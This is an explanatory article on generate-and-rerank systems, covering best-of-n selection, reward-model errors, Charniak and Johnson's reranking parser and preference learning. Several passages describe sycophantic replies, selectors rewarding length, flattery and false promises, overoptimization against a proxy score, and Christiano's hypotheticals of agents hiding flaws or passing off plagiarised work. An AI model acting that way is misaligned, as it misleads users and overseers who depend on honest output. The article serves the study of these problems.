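# Generate-and-rerank systems: choosing among a model's candidate outputs with an imperfect selector

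## What is a generate-and-rerank system, and how can its selector be wrong?

In a generate-and-rerank system, one model, the generator, proposes several candidate outputs for the same input. A selector, usually a separately trained model, then scores the candidates, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Eugene Charniak and Mark Johnson built a well-known early example in 2005, a parser (a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences). Engineers have since applied the design to translation, computer code, language model answers and robot planning.

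Suppose a customer asks a company when the bonus for inviting a friend will arrive. A language model drafts five candidate replies, a second model (the selector) scores them, and the company sends the highest-scoring one. The selector should represent the preferences of an overseer, which can be a person or a process. Here the overseer is the head of customer support, who has no time to read five drafts of every reply but has compared a few thousand pairs of old replies. The selector learned from those comparisons.

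The alternative is single-stage generation, in which the model writes one reply and the company sends it. A selector has to improve on this baseline, and *Reranking Laws for Language Generation* (Farinhas, Li and Martins, 2024) states the aim as a lower error rate than the generator has alone. With a single stage, a company that wants better replies has to change the generator or its instructions. For example, it can use reinforcement learning to adjust the generator's weights (its numerical settings) until the outputs score higher with the selector. A generate-and-rerank system can leave the weights unchanged. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as using the scoring model "as a reranker rather than as a training objective".

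Researchers also call the selector a reranker, a verifier, a judge or a reward model. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines a reward model as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a real number, higher for preferable responses. Some selectors involve no learning, such as the unit tests (small programs that check other programs) and majority votes that Iyengar (2026) counts as selectors in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. The most common selection rule is best-of-n, which draws n candidates independently and outputs the one that the selector scores highest. With n = 1, this is the same as single-stage generation. AI companies use best-of-n with large n in their own research. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, using a learned scoring model and computation equivalent to 256 samples, though the product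 released that day did not include the technique.

### Proxy scores and true scores

The selector gives each draft a number, called its proxy score. The draft's true score is how good it is by the standard that matters, which in the example is whether the customer gets a correct and usable answer. Suppose the company pays the bonus thirty days after the friend's first purchase. The scores below are invented.

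| Draft | True score (0–10) | Proxy score (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| The thirty-day rule, in two sentences | 9 | 6.8 |
| A long, warm promise of payment tomorrow | 1 | 8.1 |
| An assurance that bonuses arrive "in due course" | 4 | 5.9 |
| The rule for a different offer | 2 | 5.2 |
| A handover to a human colleague | 6 | 4.0 |

The company sends the draft promising payment tomorrow, which has a true score of 1. The oracle score, which is what the system would get by always picking the candidate with the highest true score, is 9 for this set of drafts. Picking at random would average 4.4. So the generator produced a good draft, but the selector didn't choose it.

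### Two factors

If outputs are simply good or bad, the probability of success splits into two factors, and Iyengar builds a whole theory of selection on the split:

P(success) = P(a good candidate exists) × P(it is picked, given that it exists)

The first factor is coverage, the probability that at least one of the n candidates is acceptable, which never falls as n grows. If each candidate is acceptable with probability p, independently of the others, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.3, that gives 83% with five candidates and 99.9% with twenty, so most of the gain comes early.

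Real inputs vary in difficulty, so the chance that at least one candidate is correct rises more slowly with additional attempts than it would if all inputs were equally hard. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, solves problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. Iyengar computed 61% from the solve rates of the individual problems. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, so a selector rarely has a correct answer to choose for those.

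The second factor is 1 with a single draft, because there is nothing else to pick. Each further draft gives the selector another chance to choose badly. With p = 0.3, a selector that picks at random succeeds 30% of the time at any n, so its second factor falls to 36% at five drafts and 30% at twenty, exactly cancelling the growth in coverage. Farinhas and colleagues treat random and perfect selectors as the two ends of a scale. If a single candidate is unacceptable with probability ε, the random selector fails with probability ε however many candidates it sees, while the perfect one fails with probability ε^n. A selector can fall below this scale if it tends to score bad drafts above good ones. It then does worse than chance, and the company would have been better off with one draft.

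In practice, selectors can be far from perfect. Iyengar reports that on MATH, a majority vote over the same small model's answers stays near 43% accuracy, even as coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, reaches 98%.

### Three gaps between a good reply and a high score

A selector's score is a proxy for how good a reply is, and errors can enter at three steps. The overseer may prefer replies that aren't the best ones. Annotators (the people who compare or rate outputs) may record judgments, called labels, that differ from the overseer's preferences. A selector trained on those labels may then score replies differently than the annotators would.

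People do not always prefer the better reply. Much of the evidence concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, although such replies can worsen the user's judgment. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

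Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a model with and without instructions to put accuracy above agreement. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, 81.9% of the model's final answers were correct with the instructions and 59.6% without them. But people who discussed policy questions with the instructed model rated it about 0.8 points lower for respect and 0.6 lower for satisfaction, on five-point scales. This doesn't show that people prefer errors, because the accuracy and the ratings come from different tasks, and the instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree.

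*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a customer-support agent that answers questions about referral bonuses, a case close to the running example. One version earned extra reward in training for matching templates of human operators' answers. A judge model calibrated on human annotations preferred that version's replies in 74.2% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. With real customers, however, that version closed 78.6% of conversations without a human, against 84.4% for the other. A conversation can close without the customer's problem being solved, but expert reviewers also found a higher rate of critical errors in the preferred version's conversations (2.8% against 0.9%). Because the judge was a model, some of the mismatch may come from its errors in predicting human judgments.

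Labels, in turn, can misstate what the overseer prefers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where the same person had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. One annotator scored an identical exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100. It is hard to see what preference those scores could measure. In two public datasets, 20% and 36% of the comparable pairs differed by at least 15 points out of 100. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the share of noisy labels at 1.4% in one public dataset and up to 39% and 48% in two others. The 48% figure is hard to take literally, because 50% noise in a two-way choice would make the labels coin flips. The method may well be counting honest disagreement as error.

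A label can also be right for reasons the selector has no access to. Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims in human operators' replies and found that the records available to the agent fully supported only about three quarters of them. An operator who writes "your bonus arrives on Friday" may have checked the customer's file. A selector that learns from such replies without the file may learn only to favor replies that name a day.

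The last gap is between the training labels and the trained selector. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of replies that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness. For a question about exercise, one reply explained that it reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while the vague version said that exercise helps with weight and supports health. Across all the features, the models' choices conflicted with the majority of three human judges in 39.4% of cases, and the reward models' rate was above 50% for vagueness and jargon. The training labels leaned only slightly in this direction. When only one reply had jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the constructed pairs, the features correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12) and positively with those of a strong reward model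 (+0.36).

### Random and systematic error

Errors in a selector's scores matter only when they change the order of the candidates. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a selector which adds the same constant to every true score is numerically wrong but still ranks every candidate correctly. Errors that do change the order come in two kinds, with quite different consequences.

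Random error is noise that has nothing to do with what a draft contains. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse the simplest case, in which the proxy score is the true score X plus independent noise Z. If both follow a normal distribution and the noise averages zero, a draft whose proxy score lies some distance above the average has an expected true score above the average by only a fraction of that distance:

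Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

When the noise varies as much as the quality does, the fraction is one half, so a draft that scores four points above average is expected to be two points better than average. The proxy score exaggerates the difference, but a higher score still means a better draft in expectation. Under these assumptions, picking from more drafts raises expected quality by less than the scores suggest, but never lowers it.

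Systematic error means that the score rewards the wrong feature. If the selector gives points for length, the winner tends to get longer as the number of drafts grows, whether or not the extra words help the customer. Length is the best-documented case. Annotators choose longer answers somewhat too often. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), training on their labels amplifies this bias, and reward models rely on several such features at once, with flattery and expressed confidence among the most likely to accompany length. The promise of payment tomorrow in the table has all three features. Gao and colleagues found that true scores first rose and then fell as they selected harder on the proxy, a pattern called overoptimization. Independent, well-behaved noise cannot produce that fall, so they concluded that either the noise had a different shape or there was some other kind of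 error.

The two kinds of error also call for different remedies. Scoring each draft several times and averaging the scores reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a mistake that every scorer shares. Shared mistakes are common. Iyengar found that on one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Even error that looks random can push ratings in one direction. In Ghafouri and colleagues' data, the less consistent annotators rated the same kinds of content about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent ones did, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A selector trained on all the labels would learn some of that leniency.

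### How far selection moves the output

Best-of-n returns only replies that the generator wrote, so selection changes only how often each possible reply is returned. This change is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p/q) over the replies the final system sends, where p is a reply's probability under the final system and q is its probability under the generator alone. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A divergence of zero means that selection has not changed the probabilities.

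For best-of-n there is a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The distance formula can be derived from ranks alone. Let u be the share of all the drafts the generator might write that score no higher than a given draft. For one random draft, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n drafts, u has density n·u^(n−1), which is highest near 1, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula. The distance is 0.8 nats for 5 drafts, 1.8 for 16 and 5.9 for 1,000. It grows more slowly as n increases, and Gao and colleagues needed 60,000 samples to reach about 10 nats.

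Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound on the divergence. In their counterexample, the generator outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the selector scores 1 higher. After a few draws the system returns 1 almost every time, so more draws change very little. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact when the n outputs rarely include duplicates, which is usually the case for full-length customer replies but not for one-word answers.

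The formula doesn't depend on the selector's quality. Given the same 16 distinct drafts, a terrible selector moves the output about as far from the generator as an excellent one does, but towards worse replies instead of better ones. A small divergence doesn't guarantee safety either. As Wahi notes, the scoring can have a flaw close to the generator's ordinary outputs, so that a small shift in probability is enough to exploit it.

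## How did Charniak and Johnson's reranking parser work?

Parsing a sentence means dividing it into labelled phrases and working out which phrases sit inside which others. The result is a tree. "I saw him with a mirror", an example from Huang's *Forest Reranking* (2008), has at least two trees, and a parser has to return one of them. The words "with a mirror" can attach to "saw", making the mirror a means of seeing, or to "him", meaning the man has the mirror.

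Charniak and Johnson (2005), in *Coarse-to-fine n-best parsing and MaxEnt discriminative reranking*, trained and tested their parser on the Penn Treebank, a collection of Wall Street Journal sentences for which human annotators drew the parse trees. The annotators, who are the overseer here, provided an answer for every test sentence, so researchers can measure the generator's first choice, the selector's choice and the oracle score on one scale, which is much harder to do for customer-support replies.

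The scale is the f-score. It treats a tree as a set of labelled brackets, one for each phrase, and compares the parser's brackets with the annotators':

f = 2 × (matching brackets) / (brackets in the parser's tree + brackets in the annotators' tree)

The f-score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the parser's brackets that are right) and recall (the share of the annotators' brackets that the parser found). Suppose the annotators attached "with a mirror" to "saw" in "I saw him with a mirror". Their tree has six brackets: the whole sentence, the verb phrase, "I", "him", "with a mirror" and "a mirror". A parser that attaches the phrase to "him" produces the same six and a seventh around "him with a mirror". It scores 12/13, or 92%, even though it gets the meaning wrong. A parser can therefore have an average f-score above 90 and still make errors in most sentences. *Parsing as Language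 Modeling* (Choe and Charniak, 2016) tested a parser that averaged 91.7, and only 40% of its trees matched the annotators' exactly.

### Why the generator uses local evidence

The number of possible trees usually grows exponentially with the length of the sentence, so a parser can't score them one at a time. The standard solution is dynamic programming, which builds small phrases first and then combines them into larger ones. For each stretch of words and each label, the parser keeps only the most probable way of building that phrase and reuses it wherever the phrase could appear. For example, both trees for the mirror sentence contain "with a mirror", but the parser analyses it only once.

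Throwing away the less probable versions is safe only if nothing outside the phrase depends on its internal structure. The model therefore has to split the probability of a tree into factors that each concern a small part of it. In the simplest such model, a probabilistic context-free grammar, every rule for building a phrase has a probability, and the probability of a tree is the product over the rules it uses. The two trees for the mirror sentence use the same rules except where the last phrase attaches, so the choice comes down to comparing

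P(VP → V NP PP) with P(VP → V NP) × P(NP → NP PP)

where VP, NP and PP are verb, noun and prepositional phrases and V is a verb. The words themselves make no difference. This grammar would attach the last phrase of "I saw him with a beard" in the same place.

A designer can bring in more context by splitting the labels, for example into verb phrases whose main word is "saw" and those whose main word is "ate", but the parser must then store a separate result for each. According to Charniak and Johnson, the number of stored results grows with the square of sentence length for a plain grammar and with the cube for one whose rules relate pairs of words. *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing* (Collins and Koo, 2005) gives a simpler example. Nearly every sentence contains a verb, which is useful to know when labeling words with their parts of speech. Using this fact in a standard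 model doubles the number of states, because each state must record whether a verb has appeared yet. A model that scores finished candidates needs one extra feature, which is 1 if there is a verb and 0 if there isn't.

### Candidate lists in speech recognition and parsing

Speech researchers had run into the same problem earlier. In 1989 Chow and Schwartz, in *The N-Best Algorithm*, proposed splitting recognition into two steps. The recognizer first lists the N most likely sentences using knowledge that is powerful but takes little computation, such as the sounds and the likelihood of one word following another. It then rescores only those N using knowledge that takes more computation, such as a full grammar. In one of their examples, a user said "Set chart switch resolution to high". The recognizer ranked "Set charts which resolution to five" first and the correct sentence fifth.

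This only works if the correct sentence is on the list. Schwartz and Chow (1990), in *The N-best algorithms*, report that for a recognizer with a simple statistical grammar, the correct sentence had an average rank of 1.8 and was among the first 24 candidates 99% of the time. Without a grammar, it was missing about 20% of the time, even though the lists ran to 100 candidates. Schwartz and Austin (1990), in *Efficient, High-Performance Algorithms for N-Best Search*, pointed out that longer sentences need longer lists because each word adds a chance of error. They also noticed that many candidates differed from one another by a single word. Parsers' lists turned out to have the same kind of redundancy.

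Collins (2000) applied reranking to an existing parser of newspaper text. To get more than one tree per sentence, he turned off dynamic programming and limited the search to the most promising partial trees. This gave 27 trees per sentence on average. The selector scored each tree by adding the parser's log-probability to the weights of the features present in the tree, out of about 500,000 possible features. In Collins and Koo's fuller account of the system, reranking raised the f-score from 88.2 to 89.75. That brought the parser level with one that Charniak had published in 2000 without a reranker.

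However, the lists varied in length. Charniak and Johnson mention sentences for which the search returned only one tree, so reranking could not change the output.

### Fifty trees from two grammars

Charniak and Johnson found a way to produce good lists of candidate parses while still using dynamic programming. Their generator, a version of Charniak's earlier parser, works in two passes.

The first pass uses a coarse grammar that looks at little more than the labels of a phrase, its parent and its neighbors. It produces a compact record of every tree that this grammar allows. For each possible phrase in the record, the parser then computes the probability that the phrase belongs in the tree:

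p(phrase | sentence) = α × β / p(sentence)

Here β is the probability that a phrase with this label produces exactly these words, and α is the probability of everything around it. The parser discards phrases that fall below a threshold, about one in ten thousand in the public version.

The second pass evaluates the remaining phrases with a fine grammar that also uses the main word of the parent phrase, that word's part of speech and the label of the grandparent. An ordinary parser would keep only the best version of each phrase at this point, but Charniak and Johnson's keeps the best 50. When two phrases combine into a larger one, their versions make up to 2,500 combinations, and the parser again keeps the best 50. Keeping only 50 versions of each phrase doesn't remove any of the 50 best trees. If a tree contains the 51st-best version of some phrase, replacing that version with each of the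 50 better ones gives 50 better trees, so the original could not have made the final list.

Memory use, the obvious concern, was not a problem. The number of stored results grew roughly with the 1.5th power of sentence length, from about 9,400 for sentences of 20 to 29 words to about 30,700 for sentences of 50 to 59. Finding 50 trees took two or three times as long as finding one.

These are the oracle scores on the test sentences:

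| Trees per sentence | 1 | 2 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle f-score | 89.7 | 91.4 | 94.8 | 96.0 | 96.8 |

The second tree adds 1.7 points, and the last 25 trees together add 0.8. The coverage formula for best-of-n doesn't apply here because the candidates are the 50 most probable trees, not independent random draws. But as with best-of-n, most of the gain comes early.

### Over a million features and one score

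The selector represents each tree y as 1,148,697 numbers, f₁(y) to fₘ(y). The first is the logarithm of the probability that the generator assigned to the tree. If all the other features had zero weight, the selector would reproduce the generator's ranking, so it learns corrections to that ranking.

The remaining features are counts, such as how often a phrase whose main word is "eat" has a complement whose main word is "pizza". Ten features concern whether phrases joined by a word like "and" have the same internal structure, which a dynamic-programming parser could check only by storing that structure for every phrase. Two measure how far the tree branches to the right. The largest family has about 292,000 features, which record the pieces of tree that connect two or three neighboring words. Charniak and Johnson kept a feature only if it differed between the candidates of at least five training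 sentences. They describe designing the families as more of an art than a science, since adding or removing a family rarely changed the result much.

Each feature has a weight θ, and the score of a tree is the weighted sum:

v(y) = θ₁f₁(y) + θ₂f₂(y) + … + θₘfₘ(y)

The system returns the tree with the highest score. Because there are only 50 trees, it can compute every score directly, and a feature can depend on any part of the tree.

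To learn the weights, the training procedure needs a target for each sentence. The annotators' tree won't do, because it often isn't on the list. Charniak and Johnson used the best available tree instead, the one with the highest f-score, or several trees if they tied. They then converted the scores into probabilities over the list Y:

P(y | Y) = exp v(y) / Σ exp v(y′), summing over all trees y′ in Y

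The reranker is a maximum-entropy model, the "MaxEnt" of the paper's title. Its loss for a sentence is the negative logarithm of the total probability of the best available trees. For example, if a list has three trees with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is 0.4 if the first tree is the best available and 1.4 if the second is. Training reduces the total loss by raising the weights of features that are more common in the best trees than in the whole list, where each tree counts in proportion to its current probability, and lowering the weights of features that are less common.

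The loss does not distinguish between a nearly correct tree and a very bad one. Collins and Koo, who used a different loss, multiplied each ranking error by the difference in quality between the two trees, which slightly improved results on their development data.

With over a million weights and about 40,000 training sentences, a model can easily fit accidents of the data. Charniak and Johnson therefore added a penalty, or regularizer, to the loss:

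R(θ) = c × (θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θₘ²)

A large weight now has to reduce the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. Charniak and Johnson chose the constant c that gave the best f-score on a separate section of the treebank.

The lists used to train the selector also had to resemble the ones it would later be used on. A parser does unusually well on sentences from its own training data. Training the selector on lists from those sentences would have made the generator's log-probability look more reliable than it is on new text, and the selector would have given it too much weight. Following a scheme from Collins, Charniak and Johnson split the training sentences into 20 parts and parsed each part with a parser trained on the other 19.

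### What the selector gained

The selected trees scored 91.0, compared with 89.7 for the generator's first choices. This gain of 1.3 points was about 18% of the 7.1 points a perfect selector would have gained. Charniak and Johnson had developed the features on Collins's lists, but the same kind of selector scored only 90.4 when they trained it on those lists. Roughly 0.6 points therefore depended on which generator supplied the trees.

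Some of the other 82% was probably out of reach for any selector. Henderson and Brill (2000), in *Bagging and Boosting a Treebank Parser*, found inconsistent annotations in the treebank when they analysed their parser's errors. Where two annotators would have drawn different trees, the oracle score assumes a selector that always guesses correctly which of them annotated the sentence. Charniak and Johnson had no accepted figure for agreement between annotators, so they suggested 97% as a reasonable upper limit on accuracy. Although that figure is a guess, it means a perfect f-score was never a realistic goal. Selectors that learn from people's preferences between outputs have an even less definite target, because there is no reference answer to compare with.

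Huang's experiments suggest that the selector's use of evidence about the whole tree, which the generator cannot use, explains only part of the 1.3-point gain. He built a similar 50-best reranker, which scored 91.43, the same as a corrected version of Charniak and Johnson's. With only local features, the kind that dynamic programming can handle, it still scored 91.28, so about nine tenths of the improvement over the generator's 89.72 didn't require a view of the whole tree. But many of the local features were new to the system. One counts five-word verb phrases that stand between the word "has" and a period. To add that feature to a generative parser, a designer would have to rework the sequence of decisions by which the model builds a tree, while adding it to a selector takes only one more weight.

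Adding still more features improved the score only slightly. Johnson and Ural (2010), in *Reranking the Berkeley and Brown Parsers*, more than tripled the feature set, to 4.3 million, and pooled the candidate lists from Charniak's parser with those from a second parser built on different principles. The combined system scored 91.49, about 0.1 points better than the standard features on the lists from Charniak's parser alone.

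### Forests instead of lists

A selector can't pick a tree that the generator didn't produce. According to Huang, 41% of the correct trees were missing from Collins's lists. Even a list of 50 trees contains little variety, because ambiguities multiply. A sentence with six independent either-or choices has 64 possible trees, so a list of 50 can't cover every combination, and most of the trees on it repeat the same phrases.

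Huang instead reranked the packed forest, the compact structure in which a dynamic-programming parser stores its options. Each phrase appears in it once, however many trees contain it, so a small forest can represent exponentially many trees. After pruning, his forests were an eighth of the size of the 50-best lists and had an oracle score of 97.8, compared with 96.7 for the lists.

A program cannot score exponentially many trees one by one, so Huang's reranker computes the local features in advance and the others from the bottom up, each as soon as a partial tree contains everything the feature refers to. For example, a feature about the piece of tree that connects "saw" and "the" can be computed at the verb phrase that contains both words. At each phrase, the reranker keeps only the 15 best versions. The search is approximate because the reranker may drop a version before computing a feature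 that would have raised its score.

Forest reranking scored 91.69. Doubling the list from 50 to 100 trees had raised the ordinary reranker's score only from 91.43 to 91.49, and preparing the features for the longer lists took 44 hours, compared with 2.9 hours for the forests. Huang's result was the best for a system trained only on the treebank, but David McClosky, Charniak and Johnson had reached 92.1 two years earlier by retraining the parser on the trees the reranker chose for a large body of unannotated text.

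Compared with 50 trees, the forest raised the oracle score by 1.1 points and the actual score by about 0.3. Huang's selector captured 24% of the available gain in both cases, so more candidates helped only in proportion to how well the selector could tell them apart.

### Neural parsers

Choe and Charniak improved the selector by replacing its hand-designed features with a neural language model, and kept Charniak's parser as the generator. The model scores each tree as a sequence of words and labelled brackets. The score is the probability of the whole sequence, computed one symbol at a time. Each symbol's probability depends on all the symbols before it, which rules out ordinary dynamic programming, so they needed another parser to supply the candidates.

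| System | First choice | Oracle score | Selected tree | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charniak and Johnson, 50 trees | 89.7 | 96.8 | 91.0 | 18% |
| Huang, 50 trees | 89.7 | 96.7 | 91.4 | 24% |
| Huang, forest | 89.7 | 97.8 | 91.7 | 24% |
| Choe and Charniak, 50 trees | 89.7 | 96.7 | 92.6 | 41% |

A stronger selector captured more than twice the share that Charniak and Johnson had, using the same generator and number of trees. Choe and Charniak then varied the lists on their development data. Going from 50 trees to 500 raised the oracle score from 95.9 to 97.0 but the score of the selected trees only from 91.7 to 91.8. Adding the annotators' tree to each list of 50 raised the selected trees' score to 93.9 and exact matches from 40% to 50%. So the selector could often identify the correct tree when it was in the list. The additional 450 trees per sentence rarely included the correct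 one and added hundreds of wrong ones.

Better selection accounts for only part of this improvement. Fried, Stern and Klein (2017) found that the gains from rescoring with neural models came at least partly from combining two models. The system chooses a tree only if the first model ranked it near the top and the second scored it highest, which tends to remove mistakes that only one of them makes. When they combined the models' scores explicitly, they reached 94.25 using only the treebank's training data.

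Leading parsers have since gone back to a single stage. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) still cites a 2018 parser by Nikita Kitaev and Dan Klein, with an f-score of about 95, as an example of the state of the art. That parser finds its tree by dynamic programming, without a reranker. It scores each phrase separately, but distant words can still affect each score because a neural network first computes a representation of every word that depends on the whole sentence. In *Exploiting Pre-trained Encoder-Decoder Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Constituent Parsing* (2026), Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid used no specialized parsing algorithm. They fine-tuned general language models to translate a sentence into a sequence of tree-building steps, and came close to the best published scores on the treebank.

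## How is a selector trained to stand for an overseer's preferences?

Charniak and Johnson could work out which of 50 trees was best because annotators had drawn the correct tree for every training sentence. A question about a referral bonus has no single correct reply, but the head of customer support can still say which of two drafts is better. Selectors for open-ended tasks learn from such judgments.

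Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had trouble with ratings from 1 to 10. Two good labelers often used the scale differently, and their ratings drifted as the model's outputs changed. In tests with simulated labelers, comparisons were almost as useful as ratings, even though a rating would seem to give more information per judgment.

### From comparisons to scores

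The standard method assumes that every output has a score r, and that the overseer usually, but not always, prefers the output with the higher one. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, makes this precise:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and four points 98%.

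To build the selector, engineers usually take a language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the weights so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices the overseer actually made. The loss for one comparison is

loss = −log P(the preferred output wins)

Suppose the selector currently gives 1.0 to the draft that explains the thirty-day rule and 2.0 to the one that promises payment tomorrow. The formula gives the first draft a 27% chance of being preferred. If the head of support prefers it, the loss is 1.31, and the training step raises its score and lowers the other. If she had preferred the promise, the loss would have been only 0.31 and the adjustment about a third as strong. Once the correct draft leads by two points, the loss is 0.13, and further training on this comparison changes the scores little. The selector uses the same weights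 for every prompt, so the step also changes the scores of similar drafts for other customers. A few thousand comparisons can therefore train the selector to score replies nobody has compared, but a mistake learned from one comparison can also affect those scores.

Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the comparisons leave the overall level of the scores open, which doesn't matter for ranking.

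The model also uses how consistently the overseer prefers one output to estimate its lead in score. If she picks draft A in 73 of 100 repeated comparisons, the best-fitting lead is one point, and if she picks it in 98, the lead is about four. This works badly for slips of attention, which happen even when one output is obviously better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) therefore assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, the predicted probability never goes above 95%, and a careless label on a pair with a four-point lead adds 2.7 to the training loss instead of 4.0, so it distorts the scores less.

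All this has the same form as the parser's reranker. Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers four outputs at a time and used the probability

P(output i is chosen) = exp r(i) / Σ exp r(j), summing over the four outputs

This is Charniak and Johnson's formula for a list of trees, and with two outputs it reduces to Bradley–Terry. In both cases the selector scores whole outputs and learns to rank the best one first. A neural network now replaces the hand-designed features, and a person's choice replaces the annotators' tree.

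### The case for scoring proposals

Paul Christiano argued for this arrangement before he helped to build it. He described an "approval-directed" agent, which estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. A goal-directed agent instead does whatever best serves its goal, so someone who specifies that goal slightly wrong may get a system that works against its users and has reason to hide the problem. An approval-directed agent only needs the overseer to judge the proposed action. If the overseer rates carelessly, Christiano expected lackluster behavior that people would soon notice and correct. But the overseer's judgment also limits how well the agent can perform. An approval-directed chess player makes the moves that its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best ones.

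Training an agent on the overseer's scores can work in cases where copying her fails. In Christiano's example, the overseer stacks blocks quickly into a tower, which stands 99% of the time. A clumsier agent that copies her fast movements knocks the tower over every time. It would do better by stacking slowly, but the overseer never does that, so the agent has no example to copy. An overseer who scores towers can give the slowly built one a good score. Inferring the overseer's goal from her behavior is also difficult, because if she always builds a perfect tower, her behavior gives no evidence about whether she would prefer a tall, shaky tower or a short, stable one.

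Scoring has its own weakness, which is that the agent may know something about how an output was made that the overseer does not. Christiano illustrated this with plagiarism. An agent that has to draw an original picture copies an existing one with some changes. The agent needs to look at only one picture to do this, but the overseer would have to consider every existing picture to rule out copying. She may therefore give the copy a high score even if she is much more intelligent than the agent. The head of support is in a similar position when a draft names a payment date and she can't see the customer's file.

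Christiano suggested training the agent to explain its work, for example by pointing out existing pictures that resemble its own. But this conflicts with training it to score well, because a helpful explanation will sometimes lower the score.

### Robots, summaries and labelers' shortcuts

Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds to choose between them. On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward function. Teaching a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward function was available, took 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. This study and the two on summaries below used the scores for reinforcement learning, but a selector for best-of-n learns the same way.

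Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to make a model continue stories in a happier tone. For summaries they collected 60,000, and the resulting model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. But they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the model's summaries for 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles.

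Sentences copied from an article are usually accurate. On Reddit posts, 26 of 30 summaries from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying. But the researchers didn't think this guidance explained why labelers preferred copied sentences to good human summaries. They suspected that some labelers looked mainly for copied text, because it is quick to check and usually accurate. If so, the selector learned this shortcut along with the labelers' preferences.

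For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues changed how they worked with labelers. They gave the labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their choices against the researchers' own. The table compares agreement on Reddit summaries in the two projects. The last column corrects for guessing, since two people choosing at random agree 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two.

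| Who is compared | Options | Agreement | Share of the way from chance to full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: two labelers | 4 | 46% | 28% |
| 2019: a researcher and a labeler | 4 | 38% | 17% |
| 2019: two researchers | 4 | 61% | 48% |
| 2020: a researcher and a labeler | 2 | 77% | 54% |
| 2020: two researchers | 2 | 73% | 46% |

By this rough measure, the researchers agreed with one another about equally in both years, while their agreement with labelers tripled. In 2019 the labelers also agreed more with each other than with the researchers, as one would expect if they were using the same shortcut, although the margins of error nearly overlap.

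Even careful researchers who know exactly what they want agree on only about 73% of pairs. If each pair has a right answer, and two researchers find it independently and equally often, then each is right about 84% of the time. A perfect selector would therefore contradict about 16% of either researcher's labels, so a selector that matches held-out labels only moderately well is not necessarily bad.

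### Selectors in current use

Many selectors in 2025 and 2026 are still reward models of this kind. They score drafts quickly, which helps when a system has hundreds of them, but they give no reasons for their scores. Other selectors write a critique of each draft before scoring it. This lets them check a calculation or compare a claim with a document step by step, and a person can inspect the critique. However, writing a critique takes more computation per draft, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that determined the score.

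Rubric-based judges are general language models given written criteria and sometimes a few examples. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, built one at Meta to detect sycophancy. Their judge first labels the user's claim, for example as valid, refuted or contested. It then places the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A reply counts as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The judge matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 replies.

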